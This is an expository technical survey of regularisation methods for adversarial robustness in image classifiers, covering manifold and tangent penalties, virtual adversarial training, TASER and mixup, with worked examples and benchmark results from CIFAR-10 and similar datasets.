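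The normal part of the gradient is usually larger because there are many more normal directions than tangent ones. Suppose that a network is equally sensitive in all 3,072 directions of CIFAR-10, roughly as Shamir and colleagues' experiments suggest, and that 20 of these directions are tangent. The tangent part then makes up 0.65% of the squared gradient norm. Removing it would increase the distance to the boundary by 0.3%, while removing the normal part would multiply that distance by about 12.

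Penalising the two parts also affects accuracy differently. If two classes lie on one connected manifold, $f$ must change somewhere along it, so a strong enough tangent penalty conflicts with accuracy. If the data lie exactly on the manifold, the normal part can be zero without any loss of accuracy, but on real images removing it may discard fragile features that help predict the class.

### Smoothness along the data

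Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, wanted to learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They assume that points close together along the manifold tend to have the same label. Unlabelled points reveal where the manifold is, and so where the labels should change slowly. Their method minimises

$$\text{average loss} + \gamma_A \|f\|_K^2 + \gamma_I \int_M \|\nabla_T f(x)\|^2 \, dP(x).$$

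The integral is the average squared tangent gradient over the data. The middle term penalises the complexity of $f$ over the whole input space, and $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_I$ set the strengths of the two penalties.

Nobody knows $M$ for real data, so they estimate the integral from a graph that connects the $n$ data points. Each pair has a weight $W_{ij}$ that falls with distance, for instance $e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/s}$, where $s$ sets the scale. The estimate is

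$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)^2 = \frac{2}{n^2}\,\mathbf f^\top L\,\mathbf f ,$$

where $\mathbf f$ lists the values of $f$ at the data points. The matrix $L = D - W$ is the graph Laplacian, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $W$. (Belkin and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which only rescales $\gamma_I$.)

Take three points on the horizontal axis, at $t = 0$, 1 and 3, with $s = 2$. The weights are 0.607 for the first and second points, 0.135 for the second and third, and 0.011 for the first and third. This gives

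$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.618 & -0.607 & -0.011\\ -0.607 & 0.742 & -0.135\\ -0.011 & -0.135 & 0.146 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $f$ takes the values $(1,-1,-1)$, the boundary passes between the two points that are close together, and the penalty $\mathbf f^\top L\,\mathbf f$ is about 2.5. If the values are $(1,1,-1)$, the boundary passes through the wider gap, and the penalty is about 0.6. The penalty therefore favours a boundary in the wider gap, which is how unlabelled points help. But all three points have $s$-coordinate zero, so adding $cs$ to $f$ leaves these values and the penalty unchanged for any $c$.

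In one experiment with 50 labelled and 1,957 unlabelled handwritten digits, adding the manifold penalty to a support vector machine reduced its error on the unlabelled digits from 23.6% to 12.7%. Belkin and colleagues describe smoothness in the direction normal to the manifold as "irrelevant to classification or regression". That is reasonable if every future input lies on the manifold, but an attacker can choose inputs that do not.

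The middle term of their method does constrain the normal directions. They include it because a finite sample does not determine the manifold and the manifold assumption may fail. They also prove that the solution is a weighted sum of functions centred on the data points. If those functions are linear, the classifier's weight vector is a combination of data points, so for data on the horizontal axis it has no vertical component and $c=0$. A neural network trained by gradient descent has no such guarantee, and adding only the tangent penalty to its training loss leaves $c$ at its initial value.

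Tangent Prop penalises change along directions that the designer already knows. Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, start from the fact that a small shift, rotation or change of scale does not alter which character an image shows. For each such distortion there is a tangent vector $v$, roughly the difference between a slightly distorted image and the original, divided by the amount of distortion. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, write the resulting penalty as

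$$\sum_{v} \big\|J(x)\,v\big\| ,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. The network learns that its outputs should not change along any of the chosen directions, and Simard's group found that it then needs less training time and fewer training images.

The manifold tangent classifier, which Salah Rifai and colleagues introduced in 2011, learns the tangent directions from data. An autoencoder estimates them at each training image, and a penalty like that of Tangent Prop then makes the classifier less sensitive along them. The method can therefore handle variation that nobody can write down as a formula. But whether the directions are learned or specified by hand, penalising sensitivity along six of them in a 784-pixel image has no direct effect on the other 778. Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold training had the same limitation and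 gave no protection against ordinary attacks.

### The most sensitive direction

Virtual adversarial training penalises change in whichever direction the network's predictions are most sensitive, so it can reach normal directions. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, define the penalty at an image $x$ as

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x+r)\,\big],$$

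where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this penalty compares the network with itself and needs no label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

Finding the best $r$ takes an extra step, because $D$ is smallest at $r=0$ and its gradient there is zero. Near zero, $D \approx \frac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The best direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Computing $H$ in full would be expensive, so Miyato and colleagues use power iteration, which relies on the fact that repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H$ turns it toward that eigenvector:

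1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length 1.
2. Move the image a distance $\xi = 10^{-6}$ along $d$ and compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the perturbation. Since the gradient at zero vanishes, the result is approximately $\xi H d$.
3. Rescale this vector to length $\epsilon$ and use it as $r$.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce $D$ between the predictions at $x$ and $x+r$, holding $r$ fixed.

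The two-class case shows why one multiplication can be enough. If the network assigns probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ to the first class, then

$$D \approx \tfrac12\, p(1-p)\,(\nabla f \cdot r)^2, \qquad H = p(1-p)\,\nabla f\, \nabla f^\top .$$

For almost any $d$, the vector $Hd$ points exactly along the input gradient. With ten classes, at most nine of $H$'s 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 14.18% with one multiplication by $H$ and 14.25% with four.

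In the two-class case, the penalty is about $\frac12\epsilon^2 p(1-p)\|\nabla f\|^2$, which includes both parts of the gradient. For the line in the plane, it is proportional to $1+c^2$ and pushes $c$ toward zero. The factor $p(1-p)$ is a weakness, because it falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to 0.001 at $p=0.999$, so a network can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident on the training images without reducing $\|\nabla f\|$.

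Miyato and colleagues mainly measured accuracy. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, their method reduced test error from 6.67% to 5.81%, while a version with random perturbations reached 6.30%. They tested robustness only against perturbations from their own procedure, which takes a single gradient step. Their network made far fewer errors on these perturbed images than an ordinary one, but a multi-step attack such as PGD could give a very different result.

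Preprocessing may matter too. According to Yu and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 experiments used a form of whitening, the rescaling that made Tanay and Griffin's classifier fragile. If Miyato's group applied the penalty to whitened images, a tiny pixel change along a low-variance direction could become far longer than $\epsilon$ after whitening, and so fall outside the region the penalty controls.

Yu and colleagues' method, tangent-normal adversarial regularisation, applies virtual adversarial training separately along the manifold (the tangent directions) and away from it (the normal directions), so the designer can choose a different perturbation size for each. They point out that a CIFAR-10 image is often closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class, so requiring equal smoothness in every direction may blur the classes together.

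A generative model supplies the tangent directions. If its decoder is $g$ and $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to the latent code, a small change $\eta$ in the code moves the image by $J_g\eta$. The tangent step is the $\eta$ that changes the prediction most for a given length of $J_g\eta$. The normal step should be perpendicular to every column of $J_g$, but enforcing this takes a lot of computation, so Yu and colleagues only penalise its overlap with the tangent step already found.

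With two classes, this shortcut would introduce no error if the condition held exactly, because the tangent step would point along $\nabla_T f$ and the most sensitive direction perpendicular to it would be $\nabla_N f$. With ten classes, $H$ has several important directions, so the "normal" step may run partly along the manifold.

The test errors show what each term contributes to accuracy when labels are scarce:

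| Penalty | Fashion-MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training | 27.69% | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Tangent term only | 26.45% | 5.62% | 13.87% |
| Normal term only | 27.83% | 4.05% | 15.91% |
| Both terms | 23.35% | 3.80% | 12.06% |

On CIFAR-10, the tangent term improved accuracy more than the normal term did. The tangent perturbations changed the edges of objects, while the normal perturbations looked like noise spread over the whole image. The normal term should matter more for robustness, but Yu and colleagues did not test these networks against adversarial attacks.

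The method also depends on a good model of the manifold. On two noisy concentric rings with six labels, it made no errors when given the true rings, but had an error rate of 12.45% when an autoencoder estimated them.

### Random noise as weight decay

Random noise reaches the normal directions without any model of the manifold. Suppose that a linear classifier $w^\top x$ has squared loss, and that training adds independent noise $n$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every input. The average loss over the noise is

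$$\mathbb E_n\big[(w^\top (x+n) - y)^2\big] = (w^\top x - y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2 ,$$

because the cross term averages to zero. The second term is exactly weight decay. For networks, Miyato and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop that small input noise acts much like a penalty on how sharply the function varies. (Training on mixtures of examples also implies a penalty on derivatives, in directions that run between training images.)

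For the line in the plane, let the score be $at+bs$, with training points at $t=1$ and $t=-1$ and labels $1$ and $-1$. If noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the points both along and off the line, the average squared loss is $(a-1)^2 + \sigma^2(a^2+b^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $a$ settles at 0.99 and $b$ decays to zero, halving about every 350 gradient steps at a step size of 0.1. If the noise only moves points along the line, the loss is $(a-1)^2+\sigma^2a^2$, and $b$ keeps its initial value.

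The noise penalises the right quantity, but far too weakly to stop an attacker, which fits the failure of noise training in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, coordinated changes can shift a linear score up to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as much as random changes of the same size. Squared loss penalises the square of this shift, so the penalty from noise of the attacker's size can underestimate the worst case by a factor of up to 3,072. One remedy is to set the penalty's strength separately from the size of the noise.

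### Paired corners around each image

*Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, by Charles Jin and Martin Rinard, penalises change along or around the manifold to make classifiers robust. They call a classifier stable at an image if no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. The penalties encourage stability, while the ordinary loss encourages accuracy.

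The graph penalty of Belkin and colleagues controls average change along the manifold, whereas robustness depends on the worst case around each point. The penalty also needs data points that lie close together, and CIFAR-10 has far too few images for that.

To get points that are close together, Jin and Rinard resample around each image. They draw a random pattern $\rho$ in which every entry is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and form the pair

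$$x^+ = x+\rho, \qquad x^- = x-\rho .$$

The points $x^+$ and $x^-$ are opposite corners of the cube of allowed perturbations. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the corners are about 3.5 apart, while two randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart. If the graph weights are $e^{-\text{distance}^2/12}$, the weight is about 0.37 for the pair of corners and about $10^{-14}$ for the two images. Jin and Rinard therefore drop all connections between different images. Every pair of corners is the same distance apart, so the remaining weights are equal and the penalty reduces to the average of $\|f(x^+)-f(x^-)\|^2$.

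A second penalty, the Hamming term, concerns how the network computes its output. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. If exactly the same units are active at $x^+$ and $x^-$, the network is linear along the whole segment between them. Counting the units that differ gives the Hamming distance, but this count has no useful gradient. Jin and Rinard replace it with

$$\big|\tanh(8z^+) - \tanh(8z^-)\big| ,$$

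where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are a unit's inputs at the two corners. Inputs of 0.5 and $-0.5$ give almost 2, the maximum, because the unit switches off between them. Inputs of 2.5 and 1.5 also differ by 1, but give almost zero.

Each training step adds only two forward passes per image, with no search for a damaging perturbation. Training took three hours on one GPU, compared with the 80 hours they quote for standard adversarial training. The results on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$ were as follows:

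| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 69.95% | 40.54% |
| Score differences only | 34.74% | 20.11% |
| Hamming term only | 90.24% | 24.87% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Under AutoAttack, the network with both terms had 36.90% accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the adversarially trained network. The first network's drop from 40.54% is modest, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain most of the result.

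A smaller network trained with the same penalties provides further evidence against masking. For 21.04% of test images, an exact solver proved that no perturbation within the budget could cause an error. PGD failed to cause an error on 25.56%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these figures. By then, training methods designed for provable guarantees had reached 32% or more.

The two terms seem to have different effects. With the Hamming term alone, 28% of the correctly classified images stayed correctly classified under PGD. With the score-difference term alone, 58% did, the same share as with both terms, but the network classified only a third of clean images correctly. Adding the Hamming term therefore seems to allow much higher accuracy at the same level of stability. The comparison is imperfect because the images that a poor classifier gets right are probably the easy ones, which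 are harder to attack.

Stronger weighting is probably one reason this method succeeded where training on noise failed. Jin and Rinard multiply the squared score differences by a factor that rises from 0.8 to 8 during training. The penalty also acts directly on the scores, so it does not fade when the network becomes confident. However, each pass through the data samples only one of the cube's $2^{3071}$ diagonals per image, chosen at random. Protection against the worst corner depends on the network generalising from these few samples.

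### Is this still about the manifold?

If $f$ is nearly linear between the corners, the average penalty on the score differences is

$$\mathbb E_\rho\big[(f(x^+)-f(x^-))^2\big] \approx 4\,\mathbb E_\rho\big[(\nabla f\cdot\rho)^2\big] = 4\epsilon^2\|\nabla f\|^2 .$$

This method weights the tangent and normal parts equally. Like adversarial training, it depends only on where the training images are, not on the shape of the manifold. It discards the connections between different images, which carried the information about that shape.

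Jin and Rinard prove that resampling preserves the graph penalty in a certain limit, but the penalty recovers the tangent gradient in that limit only if the number of images grows without bound while the perturbations shrink to zero. With 50,000 images and a perturbation of 8/255, the penalty acts mostly in normal directions, because most directions are normal. If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, leaving 20 tangent directions out of the penalty would change it by less than 1%.

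This weakens the case for modelling the manifold. The lower its dimension, the closer a penalty in all directions, which requires no knowledge of the manifold, comes to a penalty in normal directions alone. Knowing the tangent directions could still help preserve accuracy, since the classifier has to change along them. Jin and Rinard's network lost much of its clean accuracy, so there was room for improvement.

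### Weighting directions by the density of the data

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, propose a penalty that is strongest in the directions in which the data vary least. It uses the density gradient $s(x) = \nabla\log p(x)$, which points toward inputs that are more probable under the data distribution $p$. Near a manifold, the density falls steeply away from the data and changes slowly along them, so $s(x)$ is roughly normal. The penalty is

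$$R(f) = \mathbb E\Big[\big(\Delta f(x) + s(x)^\top\nabla f(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$, a measure of curvature. The expression inside the square averages to zero over the data for any suitable smooth $f$. This is a Stein identity, and it makes the penalty a variance. A cheaper version, TASERLight, omits the curvature and penalises only the variation in $s^\top\nabla f$.

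For Gaussian data and a linear $f$, the penalty simplifies to $\nabla f^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nabla f$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data. Suppose that the points on the line in the plane have a standard deviation of 1 along the line and 0.01 across it. For $f = t+cs$, the penalty is then

$$R(f) = 1 + 10{,}000\,c^2 .$$

TASER penalises normal sensitivity 10,000 times as heavily as tangent sensitivity, whereas an ordinary gradient penalty weights the two equally. TASER would also suppress a feature that varies little but predicts the class.

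Kozyra and Reinert tested TASERLight's selectivity on points near a 39-dimensional sphere in 80 dimensions, where they could calculate the density gradient exactly. TASERLight reduced the normal part of the classifier's gradient from 0.827 to 0.055, while the tangent part rose slightly from 6.117 to 6.217. A strong ordinary gradient penalty suppressed both parts. For images, they have to estimate the density gradient with a neural network. The term $s^\top\nabla f$ also constrains $\nabla f$ in only one of thousands of directions at each image.

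Their main experiments test robustness to natural corruptions such as blur and noise. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 73.4% without a penalty, 81.4% with an ordinary gradient penalty, 81.1% with a version of tangent-normal regularisation and 81.8% with TASER. Using information about the data distribution therefore improved accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points over the ordinary penalty, which treats all directions alike.

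Kozyra and Reinert tested whether the direction matters by rotating each estimated density gradient by 90 degrees toward a random direction. On corrupted handwritten digits, an unregularised network reached 78.8% accuracy, TASER reached 86.4%, and TASER with the rotated gradients reached 82.6%. About half of the gain therefore remained when the direction was wrong, perhaps because the curvature term was still present. The rest depended on the direction, although this comparison used only one training run.

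TASER was also added to several kinds of training on CIFAR-10, including TRADES, MART and AWP, and the networks were attacked with a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images. MART gives more weight to misclassified images, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. A pretrained diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images, supplied the density gradient. None of these runs used the usual data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training images.

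| Training | Clean accuracy, without → with TASER | Accuracy under AutoAttack, without → with TASER |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9% → 70.9% | 0.0% → 10.6% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 66.0% → 65.6% | 17.8% → 26.2% |
| TRADES | 67.1% → 65.6% | 18.9% → 27.7% |
| MART | 64.1% → 63.3% | 18.4% → 28.3% |
| TRADES with AWP | 67.9% → 68.9% | 27.3% → 29.9% |
| MART with AWP | 67.0% → 66.1% | 25.7% → 31.2% |

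Gains under AutoAttack averaged 7 percentage points across the five kinds of adversarial training. The networks also became more robust to SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from many queries, so the gains do not seem to be specific to one attack. On its own, however, TASER reached only 10.6%, compared with the 36.90% that Jin and Rinard reached without adversarial training.

The baselines were also weak. Kozyra and Reinert repeated the TRADES experiment with different amounts of augmentation. TASER raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.0% to 29.4% without augmentation, and from 28.7% to 30.0% with random flips. With both flips and shifts, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.4% to 25.7% and clean accuracy from 74.1% to 61.9%. The two TRADES baselines without augmentation scored 18.9% and 22.0%, a difference larger than some of the reported gains, so small improvements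 may be due to chance.

Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the diffusion model's density gradient may be wrong for the augmented images, but have not isolated the cause. At 34.4%, augmented TRADES without TASER was more robust than any of their networks trained with TASER.

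## Training on mixtures of examples

Mixup trains a classifier on weighted averages of pairs of images and, unlike TASER, needs no model of the data distribution. It usually raises accuracy. Many papers also credit it with robustness, although the averages lie between training images and most small perturbations move an image in other directions.

### The algorithm

Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup in 2017. Each training step works as follows:

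1. Pick two training examples, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$. Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class.
2. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\alpha$.
3. Form the mixed image $\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$ and the mixed label $\tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$.

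With $\alpha = 1$, all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely. El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mixup Regularization* that as $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\lambda$ gets close to 0 or 1 and mixup approaches ordinary training, and that as $\alpha$ grows, every mixture approaches half and half.

Suppose that $x_i$ is a cat, $x_j$ is a truck and $\lambda = 0.7$. A pixel value of 200 in the cat and 100 in the truck becomes 170, and the label becomes 70% cat and 30% truck. The loss is then

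$$-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{truck}},$$

which is 0.61 if the network's probabilities match the label and 1.39 if it is 99% sure of the cat and gives the truck 1%. Training therefore favours probabilities that change evenly along the line from one image to the other.

An even change in the network's output between training images would help against some attacks. If $\lambda = 0.97$, no pixel value moves by more than $0.03 \times 255 \approx 7.7$ levels, which is within the usual attack budget, and the label moves by only three percentage points. A network that fitted every mixture perfectly would be very hard to fool by moving an image toward another training image, but an attacker can move the image in any other direction.

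### Mixing hidden states

In *Manifold Mixup*, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2019) do the averaging inside the network. For each update they choose a layer at random from a list, run two batches of images up to that layer, and average the hidden states and the labels. The averaged states then pass through the remaining layers, and the resulting loss updates all the weights, including those before the chosen layer. If the input is the only entry on the list, the method is plain mixup.

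The "manifold" in the name is the set of the network's hidden states, which changes throughout training. The method does not estimate the data manifold in pixel space. Its rationale is that deep layers tend to arrange images more simply than pixels do, so the average of two hidden states is more likely to be meaningful than the average of two images.

On CIFAR-10, the test error of one residual network was 4.83% with ordinary training, 3.82% with mixup and 2.95% with manifold mixup. When Verma and colleagues blocked the gradient from reaching the layers before the mixing point, the error with manifold mixup was 4.33%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the network rearranging its hidden states.

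Mixing examples can give the same point conflicting labels. A point halfway between a red and a blue example gets the label "half red, half blue", but it may also lie near the blue end of a line between two other examples and get the label "95% blue". In pixel space the conflict remains because the images are fixed. When the mixing is done in a hidden layer, the conflict pushes training to rearrange the examples' representations, which can bring the labels into agreement.

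A theorem describes the ideal outcome. Let there be $d$ classes and a hidden layer of dimension $D \ge d-1$. Assume that the layers before and after it can represent any function, and that the loss is zero whenever the output equals the mixed label. One can then place all examples of class $i$ at a single point $h_i$ and choose a linear map with $A^\top h_i + b = e_i$, where $e_i$ is the label of that class. Every mixture gets exactly the right output:

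$$A^\top\big(\lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j\big) + b = \lambda e_i + (1-\lambda)e_j .$$

Examples of one class may still differ along the $D-d+1$ independent directions that $A^\top$ maps to zero. Verma and colleagues call this flattening.

With ten classes and nine hidden dimensions, the representations of each class collapse to a single point. In a layer with 128 dimensions, variance within a class has to be zero in only nine directions, and the other 119 are unconstrained. Verma and colleagues write that in larger layers most directions will have no variance within a class, but this does not follow from their count.

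The measured flattening was stronger than the theorem requires. The singular values of each class's hidden states measure how widely the states spread in successive directions. In networks trained on handwritten digits, all but the largest singular value summed to 78.7 after ordinary training, 73.4 with weight decay, 66.9 with mixup and 41.0 with manifold mixup.

None of this constrains where a perturbed image lands in the hidden layer. Suppose again that the data lie on the horizontal axis, and that a first-layer unit computes $w_1t + w_2s$. Since $s = 0$ for every training point, $w_2$ affects no hidden state or mixture of hidden states, so training never changes it. Even if the classes become perfectly flat, a large $w_2$ can still let a tiny vertical step change the label.

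### Mixtures that resemble a third class

Manifold intrusion occurs when a mixed example lands on or near real data for which its label is wrong. For example, on a pocket calculator's display, a 2 and a 5 share the three horizontal bars, and each uses a different two of the four vertical bars. The average of the two digits therefore has all seven bars lit, with the four vertical ones at half brightness. Most people would read it as an 8, but its mixed label is half 2 and half 5. Mixing two examples of the same class can also cause intrusion if another class lies between them.

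The average of two photographs usually looks like a double exposure, so intrusion is probably less common with photographs than with digits. Strong mixing can still reduce accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, Verma and colleagues measured 55.5% accuracy without mixup, 56.5% with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 44.2% with $\alpha = 2$. Intrusion may be one cause of the drop, but the network may also fit so many blended images poorly.

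Intrusion is harder to see in text because mixup averages sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside a network. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn the averaged embeddings back into sentences and found that many of these sentences did not fit their mixed labels. They reduced the problem by having the language model relabel each generated sentence.

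For images, one remedy is AdaMixUp, by Hongyu Guo and colleagues, which learns the distribution of mixing weights to avoid such overlaps. In the calculator example, it should learn to avoid weights near one half. Verma and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 error as 3.52%, slightly lower than their own result for plain mixup, and note that it worked much less well on hidden layers.

Local mixup restricts which examples to combine. The version that El-Laham and colleagues describe chooses them based on their classes. Another way to keep mixing local is to combine only close neighbours, but their mixtures stay very near the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two points 120 degrees apart is 0.5 inside the circle, while the midpoint between points 10 degrees apart is only 0.004 inside. The more local the mixing, the closer it comes to moving points only in tangent directions, which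 does not address off-manifold errors. Avoiding intrusion this way may help accuracy, but it leaves even less reason to expect robustness.

### Mixup as a penalty

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, turned mixup into an approximate penalty on the network's gradient. They first get rid of the mixed labels. Because the loss is linear in the label, mixup is equivalent, on average, to keeping the label $y_i$ and moving the image part of the way toward a random training image $r$:

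$$x_i \;\to\; x_i + (1-\lambda)(r - x_i).$$

The weight $\lambda$ now comes from a distribution that favours the original image. The averages of $1-\lambda$ and $(1-\lambda)^2$, written $m_1$ and $m_2$, are 1/3 and 1/6 for $\alpha = 1$.

The next step is a second-order expansion in $1-\lambda$. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, let $p_i$ be the probability of class 1 that the network assigns to $x_i$, and let $\bar x$ be the average image. If $f$ is linear or a ReLU network, its second derivatives vanish almost everywhere, and the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus

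$$\frac{m_1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar x - x_i) \;+\; \frac{m_2}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbb E_r\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^\top (r-x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

The approximation was close on an artificial two-dimensional dataset. It may be worse for photographs, because moving a third of the way from one image to another is a large step.

An adversary who may move each image by a distance $\eta$ raises the ordinary loss, to second order, by

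$$\frac1n\sum_i \Big[\eta\,|p_i-y_i|\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\| + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2\Big].$$

The two expressions match term by term under three conditions: the average image is zero, the classifier labels every training image correctly, and $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$. The first mixup term then equals the first adversarial term if each image has its own radius,

$$\eta_i = m_1\,\|x_i\|\,\big|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),\, x_i)\big| ,$$

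and the second mixup term is at least as large as the second adversarial one. The approximate mixup loss is therefore an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss. The result covers logistic regression and fully connected networks with ReLU units or max-pooling, as long as they have no bias terms.

The protected radius depends on the angle between the gradient and the image. A single radius that holds for every image has to be based on the smallest cosine of that angle in the training set. In a small network trained on artificial data, Zhang, Deng and colleagues saw this smallest cosine rise from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training. With $\alpha = 1$, a cosine of 0.06 gives a protected radius of about 2% of the length of the shortest input.

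There is a more serious limitation. Under the same conditions, the formula for $\eta_i$ simplifies to

$$\eta_i = m_1\,\frac{|f(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|},$$

and the fraction is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, exactly for a linear classifier and approximately for a network. With $\alpha = 1$, the theorem thus protects a third of whatever distance already separates the image from the boundary. For the point $(1,0)$ and the classifier $t + cs$, the protected radius is 0.33 when $c = 0$ and 0.033 when $c = 10$. The mixup loss is the same in both cases, so minimising it gives no reason to prefer the first classifier.

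Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude from their theorem that mixup can help against small attacks, typically single-step ones. They leave stronger attacks such as PGD to future work.

### Directions in which the data do not differ

The second mixup term contains the gradient only through its product with $r - x_i$, the difference between two training images. For data with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the average over $r$ is

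$$\nabla f(x_i)^\top\big(\Sigma + x_i x_i^\top\big)\nabla f(x_i).$$

A gradient component adds nothing to this if the data never vary in its direction, and very little if they vary only slightly.

This is almost the reverse of TASER, which weights the gradient by $\Sigma^{-1}$. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the line and 0.01 across it, the covariance part of the mixup penalty on $t+cs$ is

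$$1 + 0.0001\,c^2 ,$$

compared with $1 + 10{,}000\,c^2$ for TASER. Raising $c$ from 0 to 10 brings the boundary ten times closer but increases this part of the mixup penalty by only 1%.

Mixup can even slow the removal of a harmful weight. Suppose the score is $at+bs$, trained with squared loss, where $s$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without mixup, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 halves $b$ about every 35,000 steps. Mixup averages pairs of points and so also averages their noise, which reduces the variance of $s$ by a third when $\alpha = 1$. Halving $b$ then takes about 52,000 steps.

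If the data lie exactly on the line, mixup has no effect on $b$. Mixing $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ with $\lambda = 0.7$ gives $(0.4, 0)$, and the second coordinate of any other mixture is also zero. Mixtures can leave a curved manifold, but they never leave the affine span of the data, the smallest flat space that contains every training point. If the data lie on a circle in three-dimensional space, mixtures fill the disc inside it, so mixup constrains the classifier in the direction toward the centre but not perpendicular to the circle's plane, which no mixture leaves.

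CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with some noise, so they probably span all 3,072 dimensions. Mixup therefore constrains every direction, but very unevenly. The 216 directions that Melamed and colleagues found to hold 95% of the variance have, on average, about 250 times the variance of the others, and the covariance part of the mixup penalty weights them more heavily by the same factor. If Tanay and Griffin are right that boundaries tilt toward directions of low variance, mixup provides the least constraint in the directions that need it most.

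### Strong against one step, weak against many

Mixup's reputation for robustness comes largely from tests with FGSM. In Verma and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM was 36.3% for an ordinary network, 71.5% with mixup and 77.5% with manifold mixup. They compare these figures with the 56.1% that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training. On SVHN, accuracy was 21.5% for an ordinary network, 57.0% with mixup, 65.9% with manifold mixup and 72.8% with adversarial training.

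Verma and colleagues found no significant improvement under PGD. They had not expected full robustness, because the method covers only the directions between examples and an attacker may use any direction. They also checked for gradient masking by running a long attack with no limit on the perturbation, and the networks passed. This shows that the gradients eventually lead to errors, but not that FGSM is a good measure of how near those errors are.

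Other measurements show little robustness under PGD. In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) tested a mixup-trained network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It classified 93.8% of them correctly without an attack, 3.6% after ten steps of untargeted PGD and 3.1% after 200. Under targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, accuracy was at most 1%. A network trained on CIFAR-100 had 5.2% accuracy after 200 untargeted steps.

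AutoAttack can hardly give a more favourable result, since it includes stronger versions of PGD.

### Boundary thickness and mixing with noise

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, propose measuring how gradually a network changes its answer. They draw a straight line between an image and an adversarial version of it, and at each point compute the probability of the original label minus that of the new one. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line where this difference lies in a chosen range, such as 0 to 0.75.

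For a two-class linear classifier with weight vector $w$ and that range, the thickness is $1.95/\|w\|$ if the line is long enough. For $t+cs$, it is 1.95 when $c=0$ and 0.19 when $c=10$, so a thin boundary can indicate tilt. But multiplying all the scores of $t$ by ten also reduces the thickness to 0.19, although the boundary does not move. A network can therefore have a thick boundary because its boundary is far from the data, or merely because it is less confident.

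Yang and colleagues found that mixup gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training in all the architectures they compared, and higher accuracy on images with blur, noise and other natural corruptions. They also proved that the minimiser of the mixup loss has the greatest possible thickness in a worst-case sense. Roughly, this is because every range of values of a given width takes up the same length when a probability rises evenly along a line, while an uneven rise leaves some range of that width with less. Mixup trains the network toward an even rise on the lines between training images, but an attacker's perturbation seldom follows those lines.

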